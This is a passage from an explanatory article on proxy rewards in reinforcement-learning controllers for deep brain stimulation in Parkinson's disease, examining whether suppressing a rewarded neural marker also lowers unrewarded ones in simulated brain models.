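# Proxy rewards in reinforcement learning for medical control: does suppressing one disease marker also suppress the markers left out of the reward?

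## Background: learned controllers, disease markers and brain stimulation

A learned medical controller is a program that adjusts a treatment, such as a drug dose or the strength of an electrical current, from moment to moment, using a rule it learned by trial and error. Most are trained with reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards actions that score well. The score must be based on something a machine can measure. In medicine this is usually a biomarker (or marker), a signal that tracks a disease, such as blood sugar in diabetes or certain brain waves in Parkinson's disease. But a disease affects many signals and also causes symptoms that no sensor detects, so improving the one signal in the score may or may not improve the others.

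### Reinforcement learning as a medical loop

When such a program controls an insulin pump, it reads a glucose sensor every few minutes. The readings, perhaps together with the most recent doses, make up the *state*. The program then selects an *action*, here a dose of insulin. After the body responds, the program takes new readings and computes a *reward*, a single number that is high if blood sugar has moved towards the healthy range. Then the cycle repeats. The *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Learning means changing the policy, but a policy can also be a fixed rule that an engineer wrote by hand.

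Insulin acts over hours, so a dose that looks excellent after ten minutes can leave the patient in danger by the evening. For this reason the program maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole stretch of treatment, and not the next reward alone. Gao, Naumann and colleagues, in *Model-Based Design of Closed Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controller using Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

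$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after time $t$, $T$ is the length of the treatment period, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Many medical controllers learn with an actor-critic method, in which one neural network (the actor) selects the action and another (the critic) estimates the resulting return. TD3, short for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate the return.

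A controller's observations and its reward can contain different quantities. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller whose only input is the strength of one band of brain waves, which is also the only quantity in its reward. A designer may instead let the controller observe several signals but put just one of them in the reward. The other signals then help the controller choose its action, but nothing in the reward directly trains it to raise or lower them, so any fall in them is a side effect. The reward is used only during training. Afterwards the policy runs on observations alone, so a quantity that exists only in a simulator can be used in the reward to train a policy that later has to work without it.

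### Why designers reward a marker instead of health

Designers of insulin pumps aim to control glucose so that a patient's eyes, kidneys and heart keep working for decades. The patient's health is the *true objective*, the outcome the designers want but can seldom measure in full. The controller instead maximises a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute, which here is the glucose score.

The main reason for the substitution is timing. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Carter, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated brain stimulator that chooses new settings every 100 milliseconds. In the 68-patient trial reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), doctors judged adaptive stimulation using diaries in which patients recorded the hours when their symptoms were under control and involuntary movements did not trouble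 them. A controller that learned from a daily diary would get one score for 864,000 decisions, with very little information about which decisions affected it. Other outcomes, such as a stroke or a bad fall, are too rare to learn from, and some leave no trace in anything an implant can record.

In the insulin pump example, the *target marker*, which the controller is rewarded for lowering, is blood sugar. Blood pressure and blood fats also affect the health of a person with diabetes. If the reward does not include them, they are *unrewarded markers*, whether or not the controller can observe them. *Joint suppression* is the fall of an unrewarded marker under a policy trained to lower the target marker. It would occur if blood pressure fell in patients whose pump had learned only to lower blood sugar. *Overshoot* occurs when a controller pushes a marker beyond its healthy value, which can be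 fatal in the case of blood sugar. Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it, is a general reason to be wary of rewarding a controller for changing a single marker.

### Parkinson's disease and the basal ganglia

Parkinson's disease affects about 1 to 3% of people over 60, according to *Real-world chronic recordings from implantable adaptive deep brain stimulation systems*. Its main motor symptoms are slowness of movement, tremor, rigidity and poor balance. The mix of symptoms differs between patients and changes over the day. The disease destroys cells that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to the basal ganglia, which are deep brain structures that help control movement. Drugs that replace dopamine work well at first, but over the years they tend to become less effective and cause new movement problems.

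In the part of the circuit that matters for stimulation, the subthalamic nucleus excites the globus pallidus internus, the main output nucleus of the basal ganglia. The globus pallidus internus inhibits the thalamus, which relays signals about sensation and movement to the cortex. A neighbouring structure, the globus pallidus externus, exchanges signals with the subthalamic nucleus, and the two can oscillate together without an external rhythm.

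Stimulation of this circuit long looked paradoxical. In Parkinson's disease the globus pallidus internus fires too much, and several experiments indicated that stimulation makes it fire more, yet patients improve. Rubin and Terman (2004), in *High Frequency Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Eliminates Pathological Thalamic Rhythmicity*, offered an explanation based on a computer model. In the model's healthy state, pallidal neurons fire irregularly and independently, and the thalamus relays its inputs faithfully. In the diseased state, the same neurons fire in synchronised bursts, three to eight per second, and the relay breaks down. Stimulation raises their firing rate further but makes it steady, and the relay recovers. In this model, the pattern of firing therefore affected the relay more than the amount did. Dorval, Panjwani and colleagues (2009), in *Deep brain stimulation that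 abolishes Parkinsonian activity in basal ganglia*, reached a similar view. Total pallidal output accounted for only 25 to 50% of the changes in their model's relay errors, and they credited the benefit to more regular firing. Oliveira, Coelho and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, found that how stimulation works in living patients was still not clearly understood, and thought it likely that several mechanisms operate at once.

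### Open-loop and adaptive stimulation

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants an electrode, usually in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus, and a battery-powered generator under the skin sends it roughly 100 to 180 pulses a second. Standard treatment is *open-loop*, meaning that a clinician finds suitable settings by trial and error and these stay fixed until the next appointment. The current flows whether or not the patient needs it at that moment, which drains the battery and can impair speech, gait or sleep.

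*Adaptive* stimulation changes with a recorded signal. The devices now in clinical use follow simple rules, which *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes for the trial that used the diaries. With a single threshold, the current rises to an upper limit within 250 milliseconds when the signal exceeds the threshold, and drops to a lower limit just as fast when the signal falls below it. With two thresholds, the current rises slowly while the signal is above the upper threshold, stays constant while the signal is between the two, and falls even more slowly while the signal is below the lower one. Some earlier studies let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms occasionally came back. Clinicians in the newer trial therefore chose a minimum current for each patient that still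 gave acceptable relief.

Both rules are policies in the sense used above, but people wrote them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved an adaptive mode for Medtronic's stimulator on 20 February 2025, according to *Neurotech has a timing problem*, in the newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026). Learned policies are further from clinical use. In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no commercial device that uses reinforcement learning, though they cite one experiment with it in patients.

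### Field potentials, beta power and the error index

An implanted electrode records the *local field potential*, the summed electrical activity of the many cells around its tip. In Parkinson's disease this signal often contains strong oscillations in the beta band, roughly 13 to 35 cycles per second (Hz), which accompany slowness and rigidity. Medication and effective stimulation both weaken these oscillations. Stanslaski and colleagues, who accepted signals between 8 and 30 Hz, found a usable signal in about 85% of patients on medication and 92% of those off it.

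*Beta power* measures the strength of these oscillations. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies, and the power spectrum $S(f)$ gives the strength of the signal at each frequency $f$. Beta power is the area under that curve within the beta band. In a simulation with $n$ neurons in the globus pallidus internus, Gao and colleagues compute it for each neuron and take the average:

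$$B_j=\int_{13\ \text{Hz}}^{35\ \text{Hz}}S_j(f)\,df,\qquad P_\beta=\frac{B_1+B_2+\dots+B_n}{n}$$

where $S_j$ is the power spectrum of neuron $j$ and $B_j$ is the beta power of that neuron alone.

Papers compute beta power differently, so their figures should be compared only where the method is the same. Carter and colleagues integrate the magnitude of the Fourier transform up to 30 Hz, although power, strictly defined, uses its square. Gupta and colleagues average the voltages of ten neurons to approximate the local field potential, then compute the spectrum. Neurons that oscillate out of step cancel one another in that average, so this measure depends on the neurons' synchrony as well as the strength of their oscillations. These simulations measure beta power in the globus pallidus internus, whereas the approved adaptive systems described in *Translational prospectives for deep brain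 stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* measure it in the subthalamic nucleus.

Oliveira and colleagues point out that the healthy brain uses beta activity in controlling voluntary movement. A controller whose reward keeps rising as beta power falls could therefore suppress beta activity too much.

The *error index* is the other common marker in simulations, and it sits closer to the presumed fault. It is the share of incoming signals that the thalamus fails to relay correctly. Rubin and Terman introduced it as the number of errors divided by the number of inputs, counting as errors both missed inputs and surplus spikes. Gao and colleagues require each thalamic neuron to fire exactly once within 25 milliseconds of a pulse from the sensorimotor cortex, the part of the cortex that handles sensation and movement:

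$$EI=\frac{\text{erroneous responses}}{n\times\text{cortical pulses}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of thalamic neurons, and an index of zero means that the thalamus relays signals without error. On their account, an error may occur once in a thousand activations in a healthy brain and once in every few in Parkinson's disease. But nobody can compute the index for a patient, because that requires knowing every signal the cortex sent to the thalamus, and, as Carter and colleagues note, no implant can provide that information.

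### The simulated brain

Most learned controllers for brain stimulation have never met a patient. They train on descendants of the Rubin and Terman model, a set of equations for the two parts of the globus pallidus, the subthalamic nucleus and the thalamus. Each neuron is an electrical circuit whose voltage $v$ changes as currents flow across its membrane. For a thalamic cell the equation reads

$$C_m\frac{dv}{dt}=-I_L-I_{Na}-I_K-I_T-I_{GPi\to TH}+I_{SM}$$

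where $C_m$ is the capacitance of the membrane. The first four currents belong to the cell itself: leak, sodium, potassium and a slow calcium current. The fifth is inhibition from the globus pallidus internus, and the last is the input from the cortex that the cell ought to relay. The calcium current explains why rhythmic inhibition does harm. A long spell of inhibition primes it, and the cell then fires a burst where a single spike was due.

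In Gupta and colleagues' version, the cortical input arrives as brief pulses at irregular intervals, 14 a second on average. They simulate the disease by reducing a constant current into the basal ganglia that represents the effect of dopamine. Stimulation is another current in the equation for the subthalamic nucleus. The controller sets the frequency and strength of the stimulation. The program then solves the equations for the next fraction of a second and uses the resulting voltages to calculate beta power, the error index and any other measure the designer wants.

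The networks are tiny. *Using a hybrid neuron in physiologically inspired models of the basal ganglia* lists 16 neurons for each region of the original model except the thalamus, which has two. Later versions mostly have ten per region, or about forty in all. Gao and colleagues defend this number by citing earlier experiments in which ten neurons behaved almost exactly like populations orders of magnitude larger. Those experiments show that enlarging the model would change little, but not that the model resembles a brain. Rosa So provides better evidence of that resemblance in *Basal ganglia-thalamic network model for deep brain stimulation*, the 2012 revision on which much later work builds. When she varied the stimulation frequency, the model's error index changed much as patients' symptoms do, which had not been true of the original.

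The model is useful for testing because a controller can make thousands of mistakes in it without hurting anyone, and the designer can read markers that could not be measured in a patient. But it does not simulate symptoms such as tremor or slurred speech. All its markers come from the same few dozen cells, and changing one or two parameters puts those cells in a diseased state. The markers may therefore be more closely linked in the model than in a person.

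Carter and colleagues trained a controller in a model of this kind to lower one neural signal and found that a second signal, absent from the reward, also fell. If this generally happens, designers could reward whichever marker is easiest to measure and expect the rest of the disease to improve too. But if it depends on the circuit, the treatment or how strongly the controller intervenes, a patient could score well on the rewarded marker and be no better, or even worse. When does suppressing one disease marker also suppress the markers left out of the reward, and when does that make the patient healthier?

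## A simulated Parkinson's controller that lowered a signal it was not rewarded for

In 2025, Carter and colleagues trained a TD3 agent on a model brain with ten neurons in each region. The agent stimulates the subthalamic nucleus, and both markers are measured in the globus pallidus internus. The target marker was the strength of 1 to 20 Hz oscillations in the pallidal neurons' *synaptic conductance*, which rises when a neuron fires, then decays, and determines how strongly the neuron acts on the cells it contacts. The unrewarded marker was beta power, defined here as 13 to 30 Hz, in the same neurons' voltage.

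Carter and colleagues wanted an agent that could keep learning inside a patient after training in simulation. They therefore needed a reward that a device could obtain from a living brain, which ruled out the error index that most earlier learned controllers relied on. They argue that conductance qualifies because a device could calculate it from the firing times of pallidal neurons and estimate those times from local field potentials.

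### Observations, actions and reward

At each step the agent receives six numbers. Four of them describe the conductance signal over the step just ended: its standard deviation and the three *Hjorth parameters*, which researchers also use to detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings. For a signal $x$ with $N$ samples, mean $\bar{x}$ and rate of change $\dot{x}$, these are

$$A(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2,\qquad M(x)=\sqrt{\frac{A(\dot{x})}{A(x)}},\qquad C(x)=\frac{M(\dot{x})}{M(x)}$$

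The activity $A$ is the variance, so it adds no information beyond the standard deviation, which is also one of the six numbers. The mobility $M$ rises with the signal's typical frequency, and the complexity $C$ equals 1 for a pure sine wave and grows as the signal departs from that shape. The fifth number is beta power, and the sixth is the sample entropy of the subthalamic signal, which is low when short stretches of the signal keep repeating, as they do in Parkinson's disease.

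The agent then sets a frequency between 0 and 185 Hz and a current between 0 and 5,000 microamps per square centimetre (µA/cm²). Each pulse lasts 300 microseconds, half in one direction and half in the other, so that no net charge builds up in the tissue. The setting holds for 100 milliseconds, then the agent receives its reward and chooses again.

Carter and colleagues describe the step length as a compromise, because a shorter step lets the agent react faster but contains less information about the state of the brain. They also wanted every step to include at least one pulse from the cortex. That requirement matters for an agent rewarded for the error index, but it should make little difference here. In the network that Rubin and Terman designed, the thalamus sends no signals back to the basal ganglia, so the cortical pulses that reach the thalamus cannot affect either pallidal signal.

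The reward combines two costs:

$$r=-0.68\,r_1-0.32\,r_2$$

The first cost, $r_1$, is the conductance power between 1 and 20 Hz, averaged over the ten neurons. The second is a penalty for stimulation. With the frequency $f$ in hertz and the current $a$ in µA/cm², it comes to

$$r_2=0.85\,\frac{f}{185}+0.15\,\frac{a}{5000}$$

Carter and colleagues weighted frequency heavily because sustained high-frequency stimulation can cause a weak voice, disturbed eye movements and nausea. They arrived at the weight of 0.85 by trial and error. With this weighting, one extra hertz adds as much to the penalty as 153 extra µA/cm². They do not give the scale of $r_1$, so the weights of 0.68 and 0.32 do not show how much the penalty mattered. If $r_1$ was added as a raw figure in the thousands, a penalty between 0 and 1 would have had almost no influence.

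Each training episode lasted ten steps, or one second of simulated brain activity. Training stopped after 5,000 steps, or earlier if the average return had levelled off. The agent therefore learned from at most 500 seconds of simulated activity, a little over eight minutes.

### The results

Carter and colleagues compared the trained agent with open-loop stimulation at a constant 130 Hz and 2,500 µA/cm², settings they took from an earlier study.

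| Condition | Conductance power, 1–20 Hz (rewarded) | Beta power, 13–30 Hz (unrewarded) | Stimulation power (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 2,200 | 348,000 | none |
| Parkinson's model, untreated | 3,140 | 896,000 | none |
| Open-loop stimulation | 1,360 | 361,000 | 494 |
| Learned controller | 1,260 | 336,000 | 341 |

The two markers have different scales, so their figures can be compared only within a column. Carter and colleagues also measured conductance power over each 100-millisecond step but beta power over each full second. Stimulation power is the square root of the average squared current, which increases with both the strength and the number of pulses.

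The learned controller lowered conductance power by 60% and beta power by 62.5% relative to the untreated model, leaving both below their healthy values. Compared with open-loop stimulation, it lowered conductance power by a further 7.35% and beta power by a further 6.93%, and used 31% less stimulation power. Carter and colleagues had also hoped to compare it with an earlier learned controller that used the error index, but the paper describing that controller gave no formula for the index. When they rebuilt the system with a formula from elsewhere, the results differed greatly from the published ones, so they report only the comparison with open-loop stimulation at a single fixed setting.

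The paper reports that beta power was "still successfully suppressed during evaluation of the agent" although the reward had left it out. The figures in the table give much less support than this wording does to the idea that the agent generalised from correcting one sign of the disease to correcting the disease itself.

### How much of the fall came from learning

Open-loop stimulation has no reward and learns nothing, yet it produced nearly all of the improvement in both markers. As a share of the fall under the learned controller, the fall under fixed stimulation was

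$$\frac{3140-1360}{3140-1260}=\frac{1780}{1880}\approx 95\%$$

for conductance power and

$$\frac{896{,}000-361{,}000}{896{,}000-336{,}000}=\frac{535{,}000}{560{,}000}\approx 96\%$$

for beta power. Strong, regular pulses at 130 Hz lower both signals in this model, whatever the purpose of the device that sends them. Learning can account for only the last 100 units of conductance power and the last 25,000 units of beta power. That is where the figure of about 7% comes from: it expresses the small extra fall relative to the open-loop values. Relative to the untreated disease, the extra fall is about 3% for each marker.

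Even this remainder may have little to do with adaptation. On average the agent chose 135 Hz and 1,690 µA/cm², a frequency close to that of the fixed stimulation and a current about a third lower. In models of this type, a small change in a fixed frequency can have a large effect. In *Platform for Model-Based Design and Testing for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Jovanov, Naumann and colleagues applied constant stimulation at six frequencies to a closely related model. Beta power was between 85 and 107 on their scale without treatment, 23.8 at 130 Hz, 8.8 at 140 Hz and 15.0 at 150 Hz. It was therefore 63% lower at 140 Hz than at 130 Hz. They used a much weaker current of 300 µA/cm², so the effect may differ in size at Carter and colleagues' settings. Still, a shift from 130 to 135 Hz could plausibly change beta power by 7% without any learning.

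The reported stimulation power offers a hint about how much the agent varied its settings. A constant train of 300-microsecond pulses at the agent's average settings would have a power of

$$1690\times\sqrt{135\times 0.0003}\approx 340$$

and Carter and colleagues report 341. Squaring gives large currents extra weight, so a varying current has a higher root mean square than a steady one with the same average. Had the current alternated between 1,000 and 2,380 µA/cm², for example, the power would have been about 367. If they calculated the figure over the whole signal, the agent must have held its current nearly constant. If they calculated it for each step and then averaged, the close match reveals nothing, because swings in the current would cancel out. Their description fits either method.

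A nearly constant policy would not be surprising, because the simulated disease does not fluctuate with medication, sleep or movement, as it does in patients, so the controller may have little to adapt to. The comparisons lack an open-loop run at 135 Hz and 1,690 µA/cm². If that run produced the same two values as the agent, training would have amounted to finding a better fixed setting. That would still be useful, since clinicians now search for settings by hand, but it would not be evidence that a policy aimed at one marker learns a skill that extends to another.

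The size of the difference is also uncertain, because Carter and colleagues report only one average for each condition, without the spread or the number of runs. These averages can't show whether the difference exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. Results in such a simulation depend on the neurons' random starting states, and a TD3 agent's training also depends on the random actions it tries, so two agents with the same reward could easily end at different settings. Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, handle this better by testing their controllers with ten random seeds (starting numbers for a program's random choices) and comparing the treatments seed by seed. A 7% advantage would be convincing if it appeared in all ten seeds in such a test.

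### A marker the agent could observe

Beta power was not part of the reward, but it was one of the six numbers the agent received at every step. The reward used conductance power between 1 and 20 Hz, which was not one of the six, although four of them described the same conductance signal.

Under this arrangement, the policy can learn to act on beta power without being rewarded for lowering it. Suppose that high beta power tends to precede a stretch of high conductance power. TD3's critics would then learn to predict lower returns when beta power is high, and the actor would learn to respond with whatever stimulation had lowered conductance power at such times.

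The result therefore concerns a marker that the controller observed but was not rewarded for lowering. We can't infer from it what would happen to a marker the controller never detects, such as blood pressure in a patient whose insulin pump reads only glucose. Training a second agent on only the other five numbers and measuring its effect on beta power would test this, but Carter and colleagues report no such run. Leaving beta power out of the inputs might change little in their model, since fixed stimulation lowers beta power without observing anything, but it could make a large difference for a controller whose settings vary more.

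### Two signals from the same ten neurons

The case for generalisation also depends on the two markers being able to move separately. If one is largely a transformed version of the other, a fall in both is close to a single result.

In this family of models, a neuron's conductance depends directly on its own voltage. Rubin and Terman give the rule

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=A_s\,(1-s)\,H(v-\theta)-B_s\,s$$

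where $v$ is the voltage of the neuron that sends the signal and $s$ is the variable behind its synaptic conductance. The function $H$ is close to 0 while the voltage is below the threshold $\theta$ and close to 1 above it. When the neuron fires, $s$ therefore climbs towards 1 at a rate set by $A_s$, and between spikes it decays at a rate set by $B_s$. Jovanov and colleagues use a different formula, in which each spike adds a pulse of fixed shape to the conductance, but there too the spike times determine everything. In both versions the conductance signal is a smoothed record of the spikes in the voltage signal. Carter and colleagues rely on this link themselves when they propose to recover conductance from spike times in patients.

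The rewarded and unrewarded markers are both calculated from the activity of the same ten neurons. Their frequency bands also overlap between 13 and 20 Hz, which is more than a third of the conductance band and about two fifths of the beta band. Bursts strengthen the connection. A neuron that fires a burst eight times a second produces a signal with components at 8, 16 and 24 Hz, because a repeating pattern that is not a smooth wave also contains multiples of its basic frequency. The 16 Hz component lies in both bands. Stimulation that replaces the bursts with steady firing removes all of these components together.

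The choice of markers adds to the problem. Carter and colleagues picked both frequency ranges because activity within them was stronger in the diseased model than in the healthy one, so both signals were certain to rise when the disease was turned on. This made the test an easy one, although a treatment would not necessarily lower both. A stimulus could in principle remove a 5 Hz rhythm, which counts only towards conductance power, and leave a 25 Hz rhythm, which counts only towards beta power. A harder test would use an unrewarded marker from another part of the circuit, such as the error index in the thalamus, which the simulator could have supplied. Implants cannot measure that index, which is a good reason to leave it out of the reward, but the evaluation could still have included it.

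Carter and colleagues calculated beta power for each neuron separately and then averaged the results. Doing this in a patient would require sensors that can record single neurons, which are expensive and uncommon in implants. An ordinary electrode records only the local field potential, and their table contains no value for that signal.

### A controller rewarded for beta power directly

All six members of Carter's team and two other colleagues later built a controller whose reward included beta power. The controller, described in *Resource-Conscious RL Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026), uses a *multi-armed bandit*, a simple type of reinforcement learning, instead of TD3. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options, tracks the average reward from each, and increasingly favours the option with the highest average. It does not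 model how one state leads to the next. Their version also has no neural network, so it can run on a chip small enough for an implant.

The list had 31 options: every combination of six frequencies from 55 to 180 Hz and five currents from 1,000 to 5,000 µA/cm², plus no stimulation. Each trial lasted one second. The algorithm tries every option once, discards the six worst, and then mostly repeats the best of the remaining 25. At first it has a 20% chance of picking one of those 25 at random, but this falls to zero over eight trials, so the search ends after 39 trials. A timer or a large enough change in beta power restarts it.

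Gupta and colleagues defined the reward as

$$R=-0.7\,P_\beta+0.1\,q-0.2\,I$$

where $P_\beta$ is beta power, $q$ is 1 at moments without current and 0 during a pulse, and $I$ is the root mean square of the current. They scaled all three to lie between 0 and 1. The middle term can have had little influence on the choice between frequencies, because the pulses are so short that the current is off for about 98% of the time at 55 Hz and still for about 95% at 180 Hz. Beta power and the strength of the current decided the outcome.

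In almost all runs, the algorithm settled on 155 Hz and 1,000 µA/cm². The table below compares this setting with the two from the earlier work. The last column shows the stimulation penalty $r_2$ for each setting, calculated as in the TD3 agent's reward.

| Stimulation | Frequency (Hz) | Current (µA/cm²) | Conductance power | Beta power | Stimulation power | Penalty $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
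| Open-loop | 130 | 2,500 | 1,360 | 361,000 | 494 | 0.672 |
| TD3 agent, rewarded for conductance | 135 (average) | 1,690 (average) | 1,260 | 336,000 | 341 | 0.671 |
| Bandit, rewarded for beta power | 155 | 1,000 | not reported | 189,951 | 216 | 0.742 |

Beta power was 43% lower under the bandit, which was rewarded directly for lowering it, than under the TD3 agent, which was rewarded for conductance. Measured from the untreated value of 896,000, the TD3 agent achieved 79% of the bandit's reduction. If the figures are comparable, the TD3 agent did suppress both markers, but a setting it was free to choose would have lowered the unrewarded one much further. The bandit's policy, once it has settled, is also a fixed setting, yet it lowered beta power more than an agent that could change its stimulation ten times a second. This again suggests that in this model the choice of setting matters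 more than continual adjustment.

The comparison has weak points. Gupta and colleagues took the other results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those conditions. For the comparison, they switched to that paper's method of calculating beta power neuron by neuron, but their beta band extends to 35 Hz instead of 30 Hz. That difference alone cannot explain the lower figure, since a wider band can only add power. They also used Jovanov and colleagues' version of the brain model, whereas Carter and colleagues cite the older versions by Rubin and Terman and by So. If the two simulations differ in their parameters or in how they scale the Fourier transform, part of the gap could come from the software. Running all three settings in one program would remove this uncertainty.

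### Short recordings and slow rhythms

The TD3 agent could choose from a continuous range of settings that included 155 Hz and 1,000 µA/cm², but it settled elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues suggest this was mainly because its 100-millisecond steps were too short. In their experiments, estimates of power from less than 500 milliseconds of signal were too unreliable to distinguish a more effective setting from a less effective one.

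The difficulty follows from how a Fourier transform works. A recording of length $T$ can separate two frequencies only if they are roughly

$$\Delta f=\frac{1}{T}$$

apart. One second of signal gives a resolution of 1 Hz, and 100 milliseconds gives 10 Hz. In a 100-millisecond recording, the standard transform has components at 10, 20 and 30 Hz and nothing in between. The 1–20 Hz band then rests on two values and the 13–30 Hz band on two values, and both bands use the one at 20 Hz. A 5 Hz rhythm completes only half a cycle in that time and is hard to distinguish from a slow drift. The result also depends on whether the recording happened to begin during a burst or in the gap before it.

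The problem affects the reward, the beta reading that the agent observed, and the conductance column of the first table, which averages values from single steps. The beta column should be more reliable, since Carter and colleagues calculated those values from a full second of data. In this respect, their evidence is better for the unrewarded marker than for the rewarded one.

Whether noisy estimates would lead an agent to the wrong setting depends on the type of error. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, so they mainly slow learning, although 5,000 steps may be too few for them to cancel completely. Systematic errors are more serious. If short recordings consistently understate the slow oscillations that remain at some settings, the agent will learn to choose those settings however long it trains. Gupta and colleagues do not distinguish between these types of error, and they did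 not retrain the TD3 agent with longer steps, which would have directly tested their explanation.

Other work indicates that a controller can learn from short recordings. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated pallidal power from 100-millisecond windows, in an 80-neuron model of the rat brain, and rewarded a controller for keeping 7–35 Hz power below a threshold with little current. The controller reduced that power by 45.2% while delivering 80% less charge than continuous stimulation. Nguyen and colleagues had two advantages over Carter and colleagues. They used a multi-taper method, which weights the same recording in several ways and averages the results. This reduces random error but does not improve frequency resolution. Their controller also based each decision on a full second of spikes, while Carter and colleagues' agent received six summary numbers from a tenth of a second.

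A controller can change its settings more often than it starts a new measurement. It could change them every 100 milliseconds and calculate power from the most recent full second, but each reading would then mix the effects of ten successive settings. Carter and colleagues plan to try 20-millisecond steps, which would require a similar compromise because a 20-millisecond recording has a resolution of 50 Hz, so its lowest component above zero lies outside both bands. Jovanov and colleagues' own adaptive controller works on a much longer timescale, using a two-second recording to determine whether to stimulate for the next ten seconds.

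### The missing reverse test

Gupta and colleagues' second possible explanation is that some of the six observations hampered learning because they were noisy or only loosely related to the patient's condition. Both explanations may be unnecessary, because the two controllers had different goals. Gupta and colleagues call the TD3 agent's setting "non-optimal" because their bandit did better on both power usage and symptom relief as measured by beta power, which they identify as the two parts of the TD3 agent's reward. But that reward contained conductance power, not beta power, and it mainly penalized frequency, not the root mean square of the current.

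By the TD3 agent's own penalty, the bandit's setting is the more expensive one, at 0.742 against 0.671. The saving of 690 µA/cm² does not make up for 20 extra hertz. To prefer the bandit's setting, the TD3 agent would have needed a reduction in $r_1$ of at least

$$\frac{0.32\times(0.742-0.671)}{0.68}\approx 0.033$$

on whatever scale $r_1$ had. Whether 155 Hz and 1,000 µA/cm² would have achieved that is unknown, because Gupta and colleagues report no conductance power. The agent may have missed a better setting because its measurements were poor, or it may have found a good setting for the reward it had.

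Because of the same gap, the question of joint suppression is only half answered. Carter and colleagues rewarded conductance and observed a fall in beta power. The reverse test would reward beta power and check whether conductance power also falls. It might not, even though the two signals share neurons, because the best setting for one frequency band may not be the best for another. Jovanov and colleagues found a mismatch between a different pair of markers. An irregular pattern of pulses, averaging 100 a second, reduced their model's error index to 0.0019, well within the healthy range, but beta power stayed at 76.9, not far below its untreated level.

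The reverse test would take little computation because the bandit ends with a fixed setting. It would only require running the model for some seconds at 155 Hz and 1,000 µA/cm², from several random starting states, and calculating conductance power between 1 and 20 Hz. A result near or below 1,260 would show that joint suppression works in both directions in this model. A result close to the untreated 3,140 would mean that joint suppression depends on which marker the designer rewards.

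## Why two markers fall together, and when they come apart

Whether a reward based on beta power would also lower conductance power depends on how stimulation affects each signal. The same is true of any pair of markers. A treatment may act on a shared cause of both markers, on one marker alone, or on one marker in a way that worsens the other. Data from untreated patients may not distinguish these three cases.

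### Three routes from a treatment to two markers

A bacterial infection raises both body temperature and the number of white cells in the blood. An antibiotic that kills the bacteria brings both down. Paracetamol lowers the temperature, but the infection continues and the white-cell count stays high. Steroids can also lower a fever, but they raise the count by releasing white cells from the walls of blood vessels into the circulation.

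| Structure | Diagram | Target marker | Unrewarded marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared process (antibiotic) | treatment → disease process → both markers | falls | falls |
| Bypass (paracetamol) | disease process → both markers; treatment → target marker only | falls | unchanged |
| Side path (steroid) | disease process → both markers; treatment → target marker, and separately → unrewarded marker | falls | rises |

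If a controller were rewarded for lowering temperature, the reward would not favor the antibiotic. The controller might well learn to avoid it, because paracetamol works within an hour or so and an antibiotic can take days. Whether the markers fall together therefore depends on which treatments the controller can use and which of them its reward favors.

### Why correlation in untreated patients does not settle the question

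Let $D$ be the severity of the disease, which differs between patients, and $x$ the strength of the treatment. In the simplest version of each structure, the target marker is $T=D-x$. The structures differ only in the unrewarded marker $U$:

$$U_{\text{shared}}=D-x,\qquad U_{\text{bypass}}=D,\qquad U_{\text{side}}=D+x$$

Without treatment, $x$ is zero and all three equations reduce to $U=D$. A million untreated patients would show the same perfect correlation between $T$ and $U$ in each case, and measurement noise would weaken it equally in all three. Giving every patient the same dose doesn't help distinguish the equations either, because it shifts each marker by a constant and leaves the correlation unchanged.

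Even when an adaptive controller works, the correlation between the markers can be misleading. Suppose the controller sets $x$ equal to its current reading of $T$. Then $T=D-T$, so both $T$ and $x$ settle at $D/2$. For a patient with a severity of 10, the target marker is 5 under every structure, while the unrewarded marker is 5 with a shared process, 10 with a bypass and 15 with a side path. Both markers are still proportional to severity, so they remain perfectly correlated across patients, even with a side path, where treatment raises the unrewarded marker by 50%.

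To tell the structures apart, researchers have to vary $x$ independently of severity and record both markers. If doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, the heavily treated group can have a higher $U$ even when the treatment lowers it.

Gupta and colleagues rely on a correlation of this kind. They justify using beta power as their bandit's feedback by saying that it can be measured in patients and is "strongly correlated" with the error index. That makes beta power a sensible gauge of how ill an unstimulated brain is, but a setting chosen to lower beta power may not repair the thalamic relay. This is easy to check in a simulator, which can compute both markers at every setting the bandit tries.

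### A worked example with two settings

A controller with several settings can often reach the same target value in different ways, and these may have very different effects on other markers. Suppose a stimulator has two settings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both starting at zero. The target marker $T$ and the cost of stimulation $C$ are

$$T=10-2x_1-x_2,\qquad C=\tfrac12\left(x_1^2+x_2^2\right)$$

and the agent's reward is $-(T+C)$. Each unit of $x_1$ lowers the target by 2, while the cost of a further small increase grows in proportion to $x_1$ itself. Raising $x_1$ therefore pays until it reaches 2, and by the same reasoning $x_2$ stops at 1. The agent chooses $(2,1)$, and the target falls from 10 to 5.

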